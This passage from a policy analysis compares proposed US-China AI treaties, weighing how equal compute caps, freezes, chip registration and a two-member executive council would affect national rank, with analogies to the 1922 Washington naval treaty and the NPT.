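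The cap is so low that the American lead in chips would hardly matter for reaching it. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in the format that Scher and colleagues use. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the cap in about 23 days. Huawei's much larger Horinger centre could in principle reach it in seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

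| | Miotti draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁴ operations for all | 10²⁴ operations for all |
| National stock of chips | No cap, but members report large concentrations | No cap, but members register all but the smallest clusters |
| Models from before the treaty | Banned if above the limit | Companies may keep using them |
| Who decides | A conference of all members, later an agency | The United States and China, each with a veto |
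| States that stay out | No trade penalty | Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips |

### What the equal cap leaves unequal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running their existing models, with only limited further training. If American models were better on the day the treaty took effect, Chinese companies would have great difficulty matching them, because the draft also restricts research into better training methods. The halt could last for decades. The starting date would then favour American companies, much as the NPT's 1967 cut-off permanently favoured the states that had already tested a bomb.

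How much this mattered would depend on the gap between American and Chinese models at the time. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models perform only 2.7 per cent better than the best Chinese ones. But American companies also have powerful unreleased models. The Miotti draft avoids the problem by banning the use of every system above the cap, old or new. This treats the two countries more equally, but both would have to switch off their best models.

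The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict research into faster chips and better ways of making them. China's chips are behind, so an equal restriction on progress could keep them behind. Members could sell each other chipmaking machines only if both the United States and China consented, so the United States could keep denying China the best ones.

In return, the treaty would largely end the American restrictions on selling finished AI chips to China, because members could normally sell these chips to one another. A government that cared mostly about using AI might like this exchange, but one that took pride in making its own chips would like it less.

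### Two countries in charge

A Chinese government concerned with rank would probably find the draft's executive council its most appealing feature, since the council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, appoint the head of the treaty's technical body and be able to veto its decisions. Any training run above 10²² operations in any treaty member country would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

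A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a fairly small model. Japan had no comparable power in 1922. In the earlier bargaining example, the council seat would count as a large membership benefit, and China would keep it as long as the treaty lasted. American senators might object to the Chinese veto as strongly as they once objected to a lower launcher total.

Other countries would rank below these two. A French or Indian laboratory would need permission from two foreign governments, and neither France nor India would have a vote. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit more powerful states over time, but the existing members would choose them. India refused to join the NPT over a similar division. Staying out of this treaty would hurt India more than staying out of the NPT did, because members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips.

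Taiwan raises a different problem of rank for Beijing, which denies that Taiwan is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without joining the agreement, as it does with the NPT. They also propose giving inspectors more limited access to sensitive military sites, but warn that unequal inspections could look unfair. Japan delayed ratifying the NPT over this kind of inequality in inspections.

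### One hundred units against ten

To see how other kinds of limit would look, suppose the stronger country has 100 units of compute and the weaker one has 10, a ratio close to several estimates of the gap between the United States and China.

| Rule | Stronger country | Weaker country | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | Ten to one |
| Both halve their stocks | 50 | 5 | Equal percentage cuts |
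| Common ceiling of 30 | 30 | Up to 30 | Equal limits |
| Same cap on each training run | 100 | 10 | Equal limits, no stocks |

Of the proposed limits, the freeze would most clearly mark the weaker country as inferior. Its limit would be a tenth of its rival's, whereas Japan resented a naval limit of three-fifths. The stronger country would find the freeze the easiest to accept, although its companies would have to stop expanding.

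Halving compute stocks of 100 and 10 units keeps the same ratio but is easier to defend in public, because the stronger country gives up 50 units and the weaker one only 5. Charles Evans Hughes made a similar impression in 1921 when he offered to scrap many American ships. The weaker country could still suffer more. If it needs 8 units to run essential services, 5 is too few, while its rival has plenty left at 50.

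A common ceiling of 30 would not mark either country as inferior, and it would let the weaker one triple its stock. The stronger one would almost certainly refuse, because it would have to give up 70 per cent of its compute. The Japanese ambassador's offer in 1934 would also have cut American battleship tonnage by 70 per cent. With compute, private companies would bear most of the losses and would expect compensation.

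The negotiators could instead set the ceiling at 100, so that nobody had to cut anything. But the weaker country's right to catch up would mean little if its rival could block the chips and machines it needed. The United States had no such control over how many missile silos the Soviet Union dug. China would have good reason to demand an end to export controls along with an equal ceiling, which would give the United States good reason to refuse the ceiling.

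The cap on training runs avoids a public ratio, but the stronger country could still do ten times as many permitted runs and serve ten times as many users. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would also require both governments to register their chips with the technical body. If the registers leaked, newspapers could compare the two totals. The stronger country could still find the equal cap hard to accept, since its extra chips would no longer let it train a bigger model than its rival.

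Whether the weaker country should accept a freeze also depends on what it expects to happen without one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use.

| American policy | China expands chipmaking quickly | China expands it slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Sells Chinese firms remote access to American chips | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
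| Enforces strict controls | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

A freeze at 10 to 1 would improve China's relative position only in the last case. In the other three, China would have a material reason to refuse, so its refusal would be poor evidence of wounded pride. Chinese leaders overconfident in their chip industry could also refuse a freeze that was in their interest, as Japan's leaders may have done in 1934.

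Unlike battleships, AI chips last only about five years, so countries could also change the ratio between their stocks through replacement, without scrapping working chips. Replacing all 110 units in the example over five years takes 22 new units a year. If the stronger country gets 20 of these and the weaker one 2, the old ratio continues. If each gets 11, both will have 55 units after five years. A split of 15 and 7 would lead to 75 and 35, raising the weaker country's share of its rival's stock from 10 to 47 per cent. Britain's "sloping line" of 1934 offered Japan a gradual rise of this kind. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, but their draft does not divide the total between countries, and the argument over rank would probably begin with that division.

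### The naval treaty as a warning

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting limits below current levels and for making governments declare what they own. Opponents of an AI treaty cite it too. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market Washington think tank R Street, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. It argues that the treaty left the other navies organised around limits that Japan no longer respected. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale.

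R Street is right that a treaty can hamper the parties that keep to it. But Japan gave two years' notice before withdrawing, and the United States had for years built well below its limits, which the treaty did not require. The article also omits the 5:5:3 ratio and Japanese resentment of it. If the ratio helped Japan's hardliners, the terms of an agreement deserve more attention, as well as the danger of signing one.

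R Street's stronger objection is that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. A 35,000-ton limit meant much the same in 1936 as in 1922, but AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap could match one from three years earlier that used 27 times as many operations. This is why they want to restrict research as well as training, though research would be much harder to inspect.

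In July 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy published a broader attack, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that because AI is a general-purpose technology, it does not suit the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. According to a note at the end of the paper, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

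Dodge and Hochberg make a good point about models, but they go too far when they extend it to computing hardware. They want strict American controls on chip exports, and those controls also depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, though clusters of fewer than 100 would be very hard to find.

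Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to welcome limits, because it could cheat as Germany did under Versailles and because a slowdown would help the country that is behind. That may be true of an equal cap on training runs, but a freeze would preserve the American lead, and China would have to cheat or refuse the freeze if it wanted to catch up.

### What each side was asking for in late 2026

Prominent Americans who wanted to slow AI development mostly wanted to keep the lead as well. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies and governments slow AI development, and wrote that this need not sacrifice the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he supported coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic has also argued that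 democracies "must lead" in AI. These terms set no ratio, but China would be cooperating on safety with a country that was still restricting chip exports to it.

American officials were less interested in slowing down. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also stressed staying ahead. Neither position leaves much room for an equal cap, which would give up that lead.

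The Chinese experts Qi interviewed saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi wanted the major economies to coordinate. The experts complained more about losing a competition than about dishonour, but a state newspaper chose them and none of them proposed any terms.

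*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. This might work because, by Rhodium's estimates, tighter controls could leave China with less compute than a freeze would. But in Gottfried and Trager's experiment, a threat made the same unequal settlement less popular. The threat could therefore give China a stronger material reason to sign while making the deal harder for Beijing to defend at home.

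American comparisons with the Cold War may not help either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers had slowly built nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is only one remark, but it suggests that even an agreement between formal equals can remind Chinese officials of the Soviet Union's defeat.

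The United States and China have so far agreed only on measures without numerical limits. At their September summit, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

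IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to go further. It wants the two governments to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. If they later negotiated a cap, China would have helped write the rules and choose the units, as Japan helped negotiate its ratio in 1922.
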